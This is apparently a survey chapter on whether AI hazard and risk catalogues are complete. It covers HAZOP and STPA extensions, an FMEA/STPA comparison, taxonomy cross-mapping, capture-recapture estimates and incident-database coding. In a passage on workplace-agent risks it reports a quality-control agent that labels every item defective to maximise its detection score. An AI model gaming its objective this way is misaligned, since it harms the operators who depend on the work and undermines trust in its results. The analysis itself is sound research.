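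The entries also seem to describe real difficulties. Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo programs on the three data sets and compared the error rates in the areas the experts had marked as hazardous with those over whole images. The error rate was higher in the marked areas in all 18 comparisons, by factors between 1.05 and 2.23. Error rates in randomly placed boxes of the same size were about the same as over whole images, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the result. The figures for KITTI are less reliable, because that data set lacks correct distances for many pixels, especially in difficult areas.

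The experiment started from the list and looked for errors, so it supports the existing entries but doesn't test whether any are missing. To test that, someone would have to start from the programs' failures and count how many match no entry.

The percentages also depend on judgement. If all 106 unsettled entries were relevant, KITTI's share would fall from 26 to 19 percent. Some of the same researchers later conceded in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) that different analysts may read the same generic entry "in considerably different ways" when they apply it to a task. In the original trial, the experts had considered about 80 percent of the relevant entries specific enough as they stood.

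To fix this, they made a separate checklist for each task, with one agreed description of what an image must show to satisfy an entry. Analysts still had to revise the list after first using it, to clear up misunderstandings. Many critical situations on their stereo checklist still appeared in none of the five data sets they checked, so careless wording in the first list does not fully explain the gaps in the test data.

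Such a percentage, like the coverage of pairs in the previous section, is relative to the list in use, so a data set could score 100 percent and still contain no scooters if the list omits them.

### Adding levels to the model

CV-HAZOP's model begins with light in a scene. It has no location for the people who label training images, although a wrong label can cause a detector to fail years later. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried to fill such gaps by adding levels. They analysed an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock, and they applied HAZOP three times:

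- At the system level, the parts include the user, the hardware and the transmission of data. "No action" in the flow of data from the camera can lead to an erratic path, because the current carries the robot off course.
- At the lifecycle level, the parts are stages of development, such as collecting data and labelling images. A "wrong label" makes the network less accurate.
- Inside the network, the parts are layers or blocks of layers. A badly chosen setting can discard information that the network needs to recognise an object.

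At the system level, "misclassification" appears only as a cause of crashes. Analysis at the lifecycle level adds human reasons for it, such as labelling mistakes, and leads to checks on the labels. Qi and colleagues say that analysts who stayed at the system level could not identify those deviations. Their method supports the criticism that a grid is complete only relative to its model, since each new level contains problems that a finished analysis of another level would have missed.

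They also changed the guide words. "More" and "less" now refer to amounts of data instead of water, and they added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" stands for data that an attacker has altered. No guide word in CV-HAZOP refers to an attacker, so a team using that list would have to fit deliberate tampering under something like "other than". A set of guide words is itself a small catalogue and can also be incomplete. Adding "perturbed" to CV-HAZOP would create 52 new cells.

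Qi and colleagues aim to cover all potential hazards, but they call the choice of guide words "arguably a quite subjective activity". Their method links deviations at different levels when they share a guide word, as "no action" and "no localisation" do. Experts may use different words for the same cause, such as "no" and "invalid", and the method then fails to link the deviations. The paper suggests a network of probabilities as an alternative, but the numbers in its example are only illustrative, and experts would have to supply real ones.

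The advice on when to stop is circular. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to skip the third level, the inside of the network, if they have found and mitigated all hazards at the other two. But analysts can't know that from those two levels alone, because the third is there to reveal hazards missed at the others.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

HAZOP examines how parts and flows deviate. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents happen when a system fails to keep itself within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works as specified. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between controllers and what they control. A controller can be a program, a person or a team.

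For every command in the diagram, the analysts look for unsafe control actions of four types. Here they are for the command "brake" in a car with automatic emergency braking:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command, and that is hazardous | The car does not brake for a child |
| The command itself is hazardous | The car takes a road sign for another car and brakes hard on the highway |
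| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes when it is already too close to stop |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The car releases the brakes with the child still in front of it |

Finally, the analysts work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, state that these four types are complete, citing the STPA handbook. This is plausible because the partition argument from the previous section also applies to commands. A controller either gives a command or does not, and the last two types are problems of timing and duration. But the types don't list the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe. Braking hard may be hazardous on ice, with a lorry close behind or when a passenger is standing up, and all three cases fall in the same cell of the grid.

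Qi and colleagues divided the second type into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", evidently because they found it too broad for machine learning. The underwater study also uses these words, but three researchers worked on both papers, so the overlap is not independent evidence that the words are the right ones.

Their main complaint about STPA concerns the diagrams people draw. Of the 31 papers they reviewed that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, their table lists only two that modelled development as well as operation, and none that looked inside the network. Watching ordinary software fail in operation may be enough to find the cause, but a neural network's failure may come from its training data or design, which a diagram of the finished car leaves out.

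Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of development and the layers of the network to the diagram. They tried it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Using DeepSTPA, they identified unsafe actions by developers, such as designing an incomplete reward. If the reward omits one of the developers' goals, the trained system may brake badly even though it has learned what the reward encouraged. They also identified network settings that make a layer extract too little information from its input.

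Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with another team's published STPA of emergency braking. They judged that plain STPA identifies hazards and their causes "partially", while DeepSTPA does so "comprehensively" but takes more time and is more complex. This is weak evidence because the researchers rated their own method, gave no counts and compared analyses of two different braking systems. They call the result unsurprising, since a diagram with more commands produces more unsafe commands. That explanation is probably right, but it means that the added entries come from the larger diagram, so the analysis is comprehensive only relative to that diagram.

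### Two methods on the same system

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, offer a better comparison between methods, because the same people applied FMEA and STPA to the same product. The product was a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models, then ran both methods on three parts of the work:

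| Part of the work | FMEA failure modes | STPA unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product to make a film | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units, and the two lists only partly overlap.

For the training data, the FMEA covered six steps in which software filters out unsuitable material, such as sensitive records or text that is not in English. Rismani and colleagues sorted the failures into four types that work much like guide words. A filter could fail completely, remove too little or remove too much, and each of these types produced six failure modes, consistent with one per step. The fourth type, unintended behaviour, produced only four. In one of those, a language filter removes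 new English words because it doesn't recognise them. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. This was one of the less familiar findings, and it came from the type that gives an analyst the least guidance.

STPA also identified the language filter, along with problems between people. The team that sets ethical and legal requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the filters. After release, the product team might never see the results of the filter that checks generated images, so it could set the wrong limits for the model. Rismani and colleagues describe these as additional findings of STPA and suggest that they rarely appear in the literature partly because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

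They do not name a finding that only FMEA produced, but their FMEA lists include failures of individual functions that match none of the unsafe control actions they describe. One example is a model that takes a long time to generate an image. An STPA analyst could record that as a late command only if the diagram treated generating an image as a command. The diagram for the finished product mainly showed what the two teams do to the model and its filters.

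Rismani and colleagues explained the general difference between the methods in their earlier interview study of 30 practitioners. FMEA breaks a system into pieces and leaves analysts to imagine how the pieces interact, while STPA includes the interactions in its model. The later results fit this account, but some of the difference comes from choices that have little to do with the methods. In the film example, STPA uncovered problems with the client's role, such as late requirements. The filmmaker's process had seven steps, two of which involved sharing storyboards with the client and using the feedback. To simplify the FMEA, Rismani and colleagues analysed only the three steps from entering a prompt to choosing an image, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem with the client. Similarly, the FMEA of the training data could have included the step "send the filter requirements to the product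 team", and "late" would have been an obvious way for that step to fail.

The same choices narrowed STPA. The researchers analysed four of the six commands in the diagram for the training data, leaving out the two about collecting the source data. They call several of their lists non-exhaustive and the whole exercise illustrative, and they warn that results can differ drastically with the scope.

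The same analyst also led every analysis, spending 10 to 12 hours on each while three co-authors commented. An idea from one method could easily have carried over to the other, which would make the lists more alike than those of two separate teams. Neither list could be checked against a known set of failures, because most of the failures had not happened yet.

The study by Rismani and colleagues weakens one of the claims for DeepSTPA. Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot identify unsafe actions in development unless someone models development. Rismani and colleagues did model it, and they found such actions using the ordinary steps of STPA. Earlier work therefore seems to have missed these entries because of where analysts drew the system boundary. Any team can move that boundary without a new method, although it still has to decide where to put it.

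### STPA for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could in principle use the same approach. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. He demonstrates STPA on the deployment of a model inside an AI company, tracing one of six losses and one of 18 hazards, and suggests using it to check the coverage of other safety work. The numbering shows that 17 hazards remain untraced, which is the kind of visible omission that defenders of grids have in mind. But the list of 18 came from an assumed threat model, so the later steps of STPA cannot show whether it is missing any hazards.

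Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google reports that it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known beforehand about the defects they found. That is a substantial return for so little work, although engineers who already know about an incident may find its causes easier to spot. The figure also doesn't measure how many other incidents the same analysis would have missed.

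## Comparing independently built catalogues

Lists from teams that worked separately are better for finding gaps than two lists by the same analyst, like those in the study by Rismani and colleagues. If one team lists a real failure that another left out, we know the second list has a gap, even without knowing how many failures there are. This kind of comparison, called cross-mapping, mainly tests completeness in the literature sense, because it compares published lists with each other and not with what goes wrong in practice.

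### How to match two lists

Cross-mapping has four steps:

1. Copy out the entries of each catalogue in their original wording.
2. For each entry in one catalogue, look for an entry in the other that describes the same failure.
3. Label the result a full match, a partial match or no match.
4. Count the entries without a match, which are the gaps in the other catalogue.

The earlier four-entry list for a pedestrian detector covers missed children, fog, varying brightness and wrong labels. A second team could write its own list without seeing the first.

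| Second team's entry | Closest entry on the first list | Match |
|---|---|---|
| It misses children | It misses children | Full |
| It misses people in bad weather | It misses people in fog | Partial |
| It reports a pedestrian on an empty road | None | None |
| It reports a pedestrian too late | None | None |

The first list has two gaps. It covers 25 percent of the second list if only full matches count and 50 percent if partial matches also count, so a coverage figure means little unless the matching rule is stated.

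The result also depends on which list the comparison starts from. If it starts from the first list, "fog" is a full match because it falls entirely under "bad weather". The entries on brightness and wrong labels have no match, so the second list also has two gaps, which the table doesn't show. Neither team mentions electric scooters, so comparing the lists in both directions would still not reveal that omission.

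The second step is the hardest, because people use words differently. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. If one list uses the word in one sense and another list in the other, someone who compares only the headings will record a full match and overlook two gaps. The opposite mistake is to record gaps that do not exist, for example by treating "hallucination" and "confabulation" as two problems when both lists mean that a language model makes things up.

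### 1,725 entries from 74 documents

Slattery and colleagues applied this approach on a large scale. They collected existing classifications of AI risks, put every entry into one database and sorted the entries into a common scheme.

The AI Risk Repository describes an April 2024 search for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, which eventually produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records to the front of the queue. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, leaving 9,343 unscreened. Stopping early nearly made them miss a paper they already knew was important, because the software had placed it several thousand records further down. A different model then ranked that paper among the first two.

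Of the 91 documents read in full, 43 were kept. The database search produced 21 of them, 13 came from following citations and nine came from experts, so the search alone would have missed more than half. By December 2025, experts and members of the public had suggested 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk, and documents not in English. The fourteen safety concerns of Abrecht and colleagues would not qualify, because they apply only to driving. The included documents mostly list risks and harms, such as job losses or disinformation, which are broader than the failure modes of a component. All four ways the pedestrian detector fails would fit into a single one of the Repository's 24 subdomains, "lack of capability or robustness". The Repository's coverage figures therefore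 apply to engineering worksheets only by analogy.

The documents yielded 1,725 entries, and Slattery and colleagues sorted them in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about each risk, and every question allows the answer "other":

| Question | Answers, as shares of the coded entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
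| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

They could code 1,480 entries (86 percent) this way. Some of the rest were not really risks (one read "Governance - Regulation"), and others gave too little information. About 8 percent of the coded entries received the answer "other" to all three questions. These count towards the 86 percent, although we learn almost nothing about them from the classification.

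The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, and it could accommodate 1,506 entries, or 87 percent:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
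| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

The 87 percent is not independent evidence that the seven domains are complete, because Slattery and colleagues started from an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the entries into it, and revised it until all the relevant entries fitted.

The gaps in the starting taxonomy are more informative. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 list of risks from language models, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, partly because it was among the most comprehensive and most cited. It had no category for three common groups of entries: failures and limitations of the AI system itself, security vulnerabilities, and problems of competition and governance. The headings Slattery and colleagues added for these now hold well over a third of the coded entries. A team using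 the 2022 list as a general checklist would have had no heading for a model that fails at its task. However, the list covered only language models, while many of the 74 documents deal with AI in general.

### How much of the scheme each document covers

No document covers all 24 subdomains. The average document covers eight, and the range is from 1 to 20.

Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain, with entries in 63 percent of documents. The rarest is AI welfare and rights, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer and appears in two documents, or 3 percent. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appear in 7 percent and were a late addition to the Repository. Unequal performance across groups appears in 16 percent, as does the loss of a shared sense of reality as AI makes tailored falsehoods widespread.

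A catalogue may omit a subdomain deliberately. For example, someone who believes that AI systems cannot suffer has a reason to leave out AI welfare. The two documents that cover only one subdomain were never meant to be complete, since one is about harm to animals and the other is about multi-agent risks. But documents with broad titles often have gaps too. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" covers six subdomains, and "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" covers three.

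The numbers also depend on how Slattery and colleagues coded the entries. They placed each risk only in its most relevant subdomain, which lowers coverage. For example, an entry on AI-generated disinformation counts under misuse but not under misinformation. But they had no label for a partial match, so a document gets full credit for a subdomain even if its entry covers only a small part of it.

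Only one person coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people outside the team would classify risks the same way. Different coders would probably get a figure somewhat different from eight, but it is hard to believe that they would get one anywhere near 24.

### How catch-all categories raise coverage

The same documents look much more complete when coverage is counted by domain, because domains are broader than subdomains. The average document covers 67 percent of the seven domains but only about a third of the 24 subdomains. Thirteen documents cover all seven domains, and one of them, on robots and other AI systems with bodies, does so while covering only nine subdomains.

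*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from an experiment with workers. It compared its own taxonomy of the risks that AI agents create in workplaces with a taxonomy of generative AI risks and an earlier version of the Repository's Domain Taxonomy, which had seven domains and 23 subdomains. Twenty-six people who worked in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare or finance each read five descriptions of something going wrong with an AI agent at work. They classified each description under all three taxonomies, which made 130 classifications per taxonomy, and could answer "no good fit" if they found no suitable category.

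All three taxonomies did well by this measure. The workplace taxonomy had a success rate of 97.7 percent, and the other two had 96.2 and 96.9 percent. These differences amount to one or two classifications out of 130.

Under the Repository's taxonomy, 52 percent of the classifications went into one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and about 45 percent went into the other six combined. La Malfa and colleagues concluded that this domain had made the taxonomy look easy to use even though its categories did not match the risks well, and they left the taxonomy out of their head-to-head comparison.

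Part of this concentration comes from the test material. The descriptions were all about AI agents at work, and agents often make mistakes. In the main collection of scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues used to build their taxonomy, 43 percent fall under the agent's own errors and misbehaviour, which they divide into four categories. Merging those four would produce a very large category too. A team could also use the Repository's subdomains, which separate an unreliable system from one that pursues its own goals.

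Even so, merging the categories loses information that participants in the study wanted. One, a family doctor, considered a case in which an agent led to a prescription for the wrong medicine. She found that the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to the patient, while the Repository's taxonomy emphasised the technical failure. Both descriptions are correct, but a hospital that recorded only "AI system failure" would know that the case fitted its list and not whom the failure had put at risk.

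A coverage figure is therefore much easier to interpret alongside the share in the largest category. A figure of 97 percent gives a very different impression when readers also know that 52 of those percentage points are in one category.

### Fifteen categories against ten classifications

La Malfa and colleagues also did a cross-mapping with all three labels. To build their taxonomy, they gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 tasks from 209 jobs and asked it how an AI agent could cause problems in each task. This produced 8,356 scenarios, to which they added 222 incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study of agents. They then sorted all of these into an existing taxonomy, adding categories for those that did not fit.

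They ended up with 15 categories and looked for each one in ten other classifications, including the Repository. A full match meant that the other classification had a category that directly represented theirs. Here are some of the results:

| Category | Full matches in ten classifications |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 9 |
| Physical risks | 7 |
| Societal functioning risks | 7 |
| Psychological and social risks | 6 |
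| Erroneous actions | 2 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 2 |
| Operational failures | 0 |
| Strategic failures | 0 |

Operational failures and strategic failures are the only categories that no classification fully matches. Eight classifications omit operational failures and seven omit strategic failures, while the rest cover them in part. La Malfa and colleagues describe a quality-control agent that halts production by labelling every item defective, because this maximises its score for detecting defects. That would presumably count as an operational failure. It harms a company without discriminating against or injuring anyone, which may be why classifications that focus on people and society omit such failures.

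The result for "erroneous actions" is harder to interpret. This category, which contains 31 percent of the generated scenarios, covers agents that misread a situation, give bad advice or carry out a task wrongly. The eight classifications of AI risk are unlikely to have overlooked the possibility that AI makes mistakes, and La Malfa and colleagues say that they mostly treat such cases as general inaccuracy. The gap is therefore in the level of detail, and the category does not identify a new kind of failure. An engineer could still find it useful to separate misreading a situation from giving bad advice, since the remedies may differ.

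La Malfa and colleagues also compared in only one direction, checking which of their own 15 categories the other classifications lacked. Such a comparison usually favours the list it starts from, because every entry on that list counts as covered. The reverse comparison would start from the entries of the other ten classifications and could show what the 15 categories lack. AI welfare, for example, is a subdomain of the Repository but corresponds to none of the 15. The same researchers wrote the categories and designed the comparison, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the matching.

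A less prominent result from the same study is better evidence for the value of independent sources. None of the 8,356 scenarios from the language model fell under "geopolitical and security risks". That category exists only because La Malfa and colleagues added a couple of hundred real cases, which make up less than 3 percent of their material.

The ten classifications are less independent than they appear. The current version of the Repository includes 74 documents, among them five of the other nine classifications and the taxonomy from which La Malfa and colleagues started. The Repository's documents also overlap in their sources. At least 27 are reviews of existing literature, and six come from Google DeepMind. When nine out of ten lists include discrimination, some of those entries may derive from the other lists.

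### Estimating what neither list contains

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see what fraction is marked. If two thirds are marked, the first catch probably contained about two thirds of all the fish. Researchers can apply the same method to catalogues by treating each list as a catch.

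Suppose one team lists 40 failure modes and another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 entries, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all failure modes, then its 40 entries imply a total of 60. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists, *m* is the number of shared entries and *N* is the estimated total. Here that is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different entries, so about ten failure modes are on neither list.

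This calculation is attractive because it estimates how many failure modes nobody has listed. But it assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure mode was equally easy to find. Both assumptions are usually false for catalogues, and both errors tend to make the estimate too low.

Copying is the simpler problem. Suppose both teams took 15 of their entries from the same survey article, so that only five of the 20 shared entries are independent discoveries. Without the copied entries, the teams found 25 and 15 failure modes with five in common, which implies a total of 25 × 15 / 5 = 75. Adding back the 15 from the survey gives 90. The estimated number of failure modes missing from both lists therefore rises from ten to 40.

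Teams that never read the same article can still have the same blind spots. There might be 20 obvious failure modes, which everybody lists, and 200 obscure ones. The first team lists all the obvious ones and 20 of the obscure ones, while the second lists all the obvious ones and ten of the obscure ones. If they find the obscure ones at random, they will share about one of them. The lists again have 40 and 30 entries, with about 21 shared, so the formula gives a total of 57, while the true total is 220. The overlap on obvious failures makes the search look nearly finished when both teams have found few of the obscure ones.

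Matching errors also change the estimate. If the person comparing the lists misses five shared entries because their names differ, *m* falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. If that person wrongly matches five pairs only because they share a word like "privacy", *m* rises to 25 and the estimate falls to 48.

The Repository offers a way to try the formula on real documents, because Slattery and colleagues report which of the 24 subdomains each document covers. We can take two documents, pretend that we have seen nothing else, and compare the estimate with 24:

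| Pair of documents | Subdomains covered | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers on language-model risks with the same lead author (2021 and 2022) | 13 and 13 | At least 12 | 13 to 14 |
| The 2022 paper and a 2024 report on risk sources for general-purpose AI | 13 and 20 | 11 | 24 |
| A 2023 taxonomy of harms from algorithms and a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence | 10 and 5 | 0 | None (division by zero) |

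The first pair gives an estimate that is far too low because the second paper largely repeats the categories of the first. The last pair has the opposite problem because one document covers harms to people and the other covers technical safety. They share no subdomains, so the formula gives no estimate. One shared subdomain would have given an estimate of 50, and two would have given 25.

The middle pair of documents covers 22 subdomains, and the estimate is that about two are missing, which matches the 24 in the Repository's current scheme. But we know to trust this pair only because somebody had already compiled the longer list. That list grew out of the 2022 paper and could itself be too short.

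Capture-recapture is still useful for detecting incomplete catalogues. If two teams worked separately on the same system and their lists hardly overlap, even after careful matching, both have probably missed many failure modes. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the lists are nearly complete, because copying and shared blind spots can also produce it.

### What merging lists can and cannot show

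An obvious response to gaps in individual lists is to merge the lists. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how far this can go for language-model safety benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts usually organised by type of risk. It compares three of these benchmarks with a list of risks extracted from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The list has 45 categories at the level of detail used for the comparison.

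| Benchmark | Categories covered, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 |
| HEx-PHI | 23 |
| SALAD-Bench | 32 |

SALAD-Bench, itself a combination of eight earlier benchmarks, covered more than the other two but still lacked 13 of the 45 categories. Zeng and colleagues name eight categories that are missing from all three benchmarks, so the three together cover at most 37.

One of the eight was automated decision-making, such as deciding whether somebody should get a loan. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models with prompts they wrote for this category. When a prompt contained a person's financial details and asked for a decision, most models gave one without any caution about using it in practice. Automated decision-making was among the categories models refused least often. By Zeng and colleagues' standard, models therefore often failed in this missing category, but their scoring counts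 only a refusal as a full success, and refusing isn't always the best answer to a question about a loan.

The three benchmarks also shared sources. HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench both drew on the policies of OpenAI and Meta, and HarmBench also drew on company policies. Capture-recapture gives too low a total when catalogues share sources, and we can check that here. HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench cover 23 and 32 categories, and together they cover at most 37, so they share at least 18. The formula then gives a total of at most 23 × 32 / 18, or about 41, but the list from regulations and policies has 45.

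Some of the gaps are open to dispute. "Disrupting social order" is another of the eight missing categories, and the phrase could include organising a peaceful protest. Someone who thinks a model should help with that would not see the category's absence from a benchmark as an omission. An unmatched entry reveals a gap only if it describes a real failure, and cross-mapping cannot determine whether it does.

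Under this condition, the number of unmatched entries is a lower bound on the number of gaps. SALAD-Bench lacked at least 13 categories in 2024, less any that we reject, and comparing it with another list could only raise that number.

Merging provides no such number for the merged list. The merged list contains every entry from every source, so comparing it with those sources cannot reveal failures they all missed. The Repository's 1,725 entries are a much better starting point than any one of its 74 documents, but that count does not measure what all 74 left out. Testing the merged list requires evidence that did not go into it, such as a new list by people who have not read the old ones or a record of actual failures.

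## Sorting real incidents into existing catalogues

An incident record, meaning a report of a real failure or harm in a public database, can test even a merged list, as long as nobody used that record to write the list. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the wording of the catalogue.
2. Collect incidents that its authors did not use.
3. Ask at least two coders (people who assign labels) to place each incident separately, and let them answer "none of these".
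4. Count the incidents that fit one entry, several entries, only a catch-all or nothing.

Take the earlier list of four ways in which a pedestrian detector fails, with "any other incorrect output" as a fifth entry. Here is how five imaginary incidents might come out:

| Incident | Entries that fit |
|---|---|
| The detector labels a man carrying a ladder as a cyclist | Wrong label |
| It misses a child in fog | Children; fog |
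| It reports a pedestrian on an empty road, and the car brakes hard | Only the catch-all |
| It labels the rider of an electric scooter as a pedestrian | Wrong label, or only the catch-all |
| It works correctly, and an employee uses its recordings to follow a former partner | None |

The empty road case counts against the list because the only entry that fits it contains no useful information for an engineer. The child in fog case fits several entries, so it doesn't reveal a gap, but if many incidents do the same, the failures may come from combinations that aren't on the list. Two coders could easily disagree about the scooter case. One might say that the detector misclassified the rider, and the other that the label is vague but not wrong, because a rider is also a person.

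The employee's misuse fits no category in the list, because no output was incorrect. This is a gap if the list is meant to cover harms, but not if it covers only the detector's errors. Coders therefore need separate labels for incidents outside the list's subject and incidents within its subject but missing from the list.

A single incident of the second kind refutes completeness in the incident sense. The testers should also decide in advance what share of incidents they would accept in the catch-all, because once the result is known, anyone can call 10 percent small.

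### Where the incidents come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports, mostly from the news, of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI systems. Members of the public submit cases and editors review them. The database held 759 incidents in September 2024 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*). In March 2026 it held 1,366, drawn from 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). On 17 June 2026 it held 1,505, about twice the September 2024 figure (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*).

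The other main collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, which held 2,249 records on the same day in June. It covers a wider range of incidents, and Agarwal and Nene object to some of what it includes, such as smog from gas turbines at a data centre. A list of machine-learning failures has no entry for smog, but that reflects the database's broad scope more than a gap in the list.

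*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger data set because software compiled most of it. It began with about 683 million records, mainly news articles in English and Chinese. Keyword filters and a language model reduced these to 264,776 reports of specific events, and another program grouped reports that seemed to describe the same event, which produced 54,386 incidents. This is probably too many, since the program produced 476 groups in a test where the correct number was 351. If it splits incidents at the same rate throughout, the true figure is about 40,000, which is still more than 25 times the size of the AIID.

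Wang and colleagues searched the two hand-curated databases for incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, with only six in both. The databases therefore contain 30 such incidents together, while the capture-recapture formula from the previous section estimates a total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53. So more than 20 may be missing from both databases, even though journalists follow the topic closely. The formula probably underestimates the number missing, since both databases rely on the news.

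The AIID also hosts several taxonomies for labelling its incidents. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms, and another, called Goals, Methods and Failures, classifies technical causes. It also hosts the AI Risk Repository's two taxonomies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the AIID chose no single scheme because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in these optional labels inconsistently. A coverage figure therefore has to come from separate studies, each with its own sample.

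### Labels that annotators can invent

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to infer technical information about incidents from news reports that give few technical details. An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which the report nearly always states. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what technology those systems used and why they failed. Using these incidents and expert knowledge, they choose likely technologies and causes for the new incident and mark each label as "known" or "potential".

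In the first trial, experts in machine learning and AI safety annotated 41 incidents, or 12.4 percent of the database then. On average, each incident received 1.2 labels for goals, 2.4 for technologies and 3.8 for causes. Just over 51 percent of the labels were "potential", meaning they were informed guesses. If none of the goal labels were guesses, then about 61 percent of the labels for technologies and causes were.

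Pittaras and McGregor deliberately left the set of labels open. Annotators who found no suitable label could create one, so no incident could end up unplaced. This was sensible for a young database, but it means the trial built a catalogue without testing it. A test would require freezing the labels after the 41 incidents and counting how many later incidents needed a new one.

The method would make even that test too easy. An annotator who has seen "distributional bias" applied to three earlier translation failures will be tempted to choose it for the fourth. Looking up precedents helps fill in missing facts when the new failure resembles the old ones, but it could hide the fact that a failure has a new cause.

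### What 499 incidents added to older lists

In a larger study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) started from existing taxonomies and recorded what they had to add. They searched the AIID and AIAAIC and found 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and met regularly to settle every disagreement. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of failure modes.

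Li and colleagues began their list of harms by combining two earlier taxonomies. They added only one harm that they had not found in the literature, "overburdening ecosystems". Their example is several magazines that received so many poor, machine-written submissions that the editors closed their online portals. Earlier authors had written about automation's possible long-term effects on human creativity, but not about its immediate effect on the people who have to read what it produces.

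They also created a "privacy and security" category. The older taxonomies already listed privacy violations as a single harm, so the new category only added detail. The final list has 41 harms, and this evidence suggests the older lists were nearly complete.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, however. One of the two earlier taxonomies came from the AIAAIC team and has nine categories and 69 subcategories, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The team tested it on publicly reported incidents from a repository that also supplied part of Li and colleagues' sample. Some of the 499 incidents may therefore have helped shape the list they were used to test. The coders also recorded only the two most severe harms per incident, which could hide a gap in the list.

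The failure modes needed much larger changes. Li and colleagues started from a taxonomy by Raji and colleagues, who had reviewed 283 incidents in 2022 and concentrated on engineering failures. Many of the newer incidents were not engineering failures at all:

| Stage at which the failure arose | Examples | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Collecting data without consent; poor training data | 112 |
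| Development and evaluation | Stating falsehoods as fact; safety features that fail | 118 |
| Release | Not explaining a model's limits; uses nobody foresaw | 9 |
| Use | Malicious use; undisclosed or unwelcome use; failure to check outputs | 301 |

Malicious use accounts for 198 incidents, many involving fake videos or recordings of real people. When a fraudster fools an accounts department with a fake recording of a company director, the software has done what the fraudster wanted, so the incident is not a malfunction.

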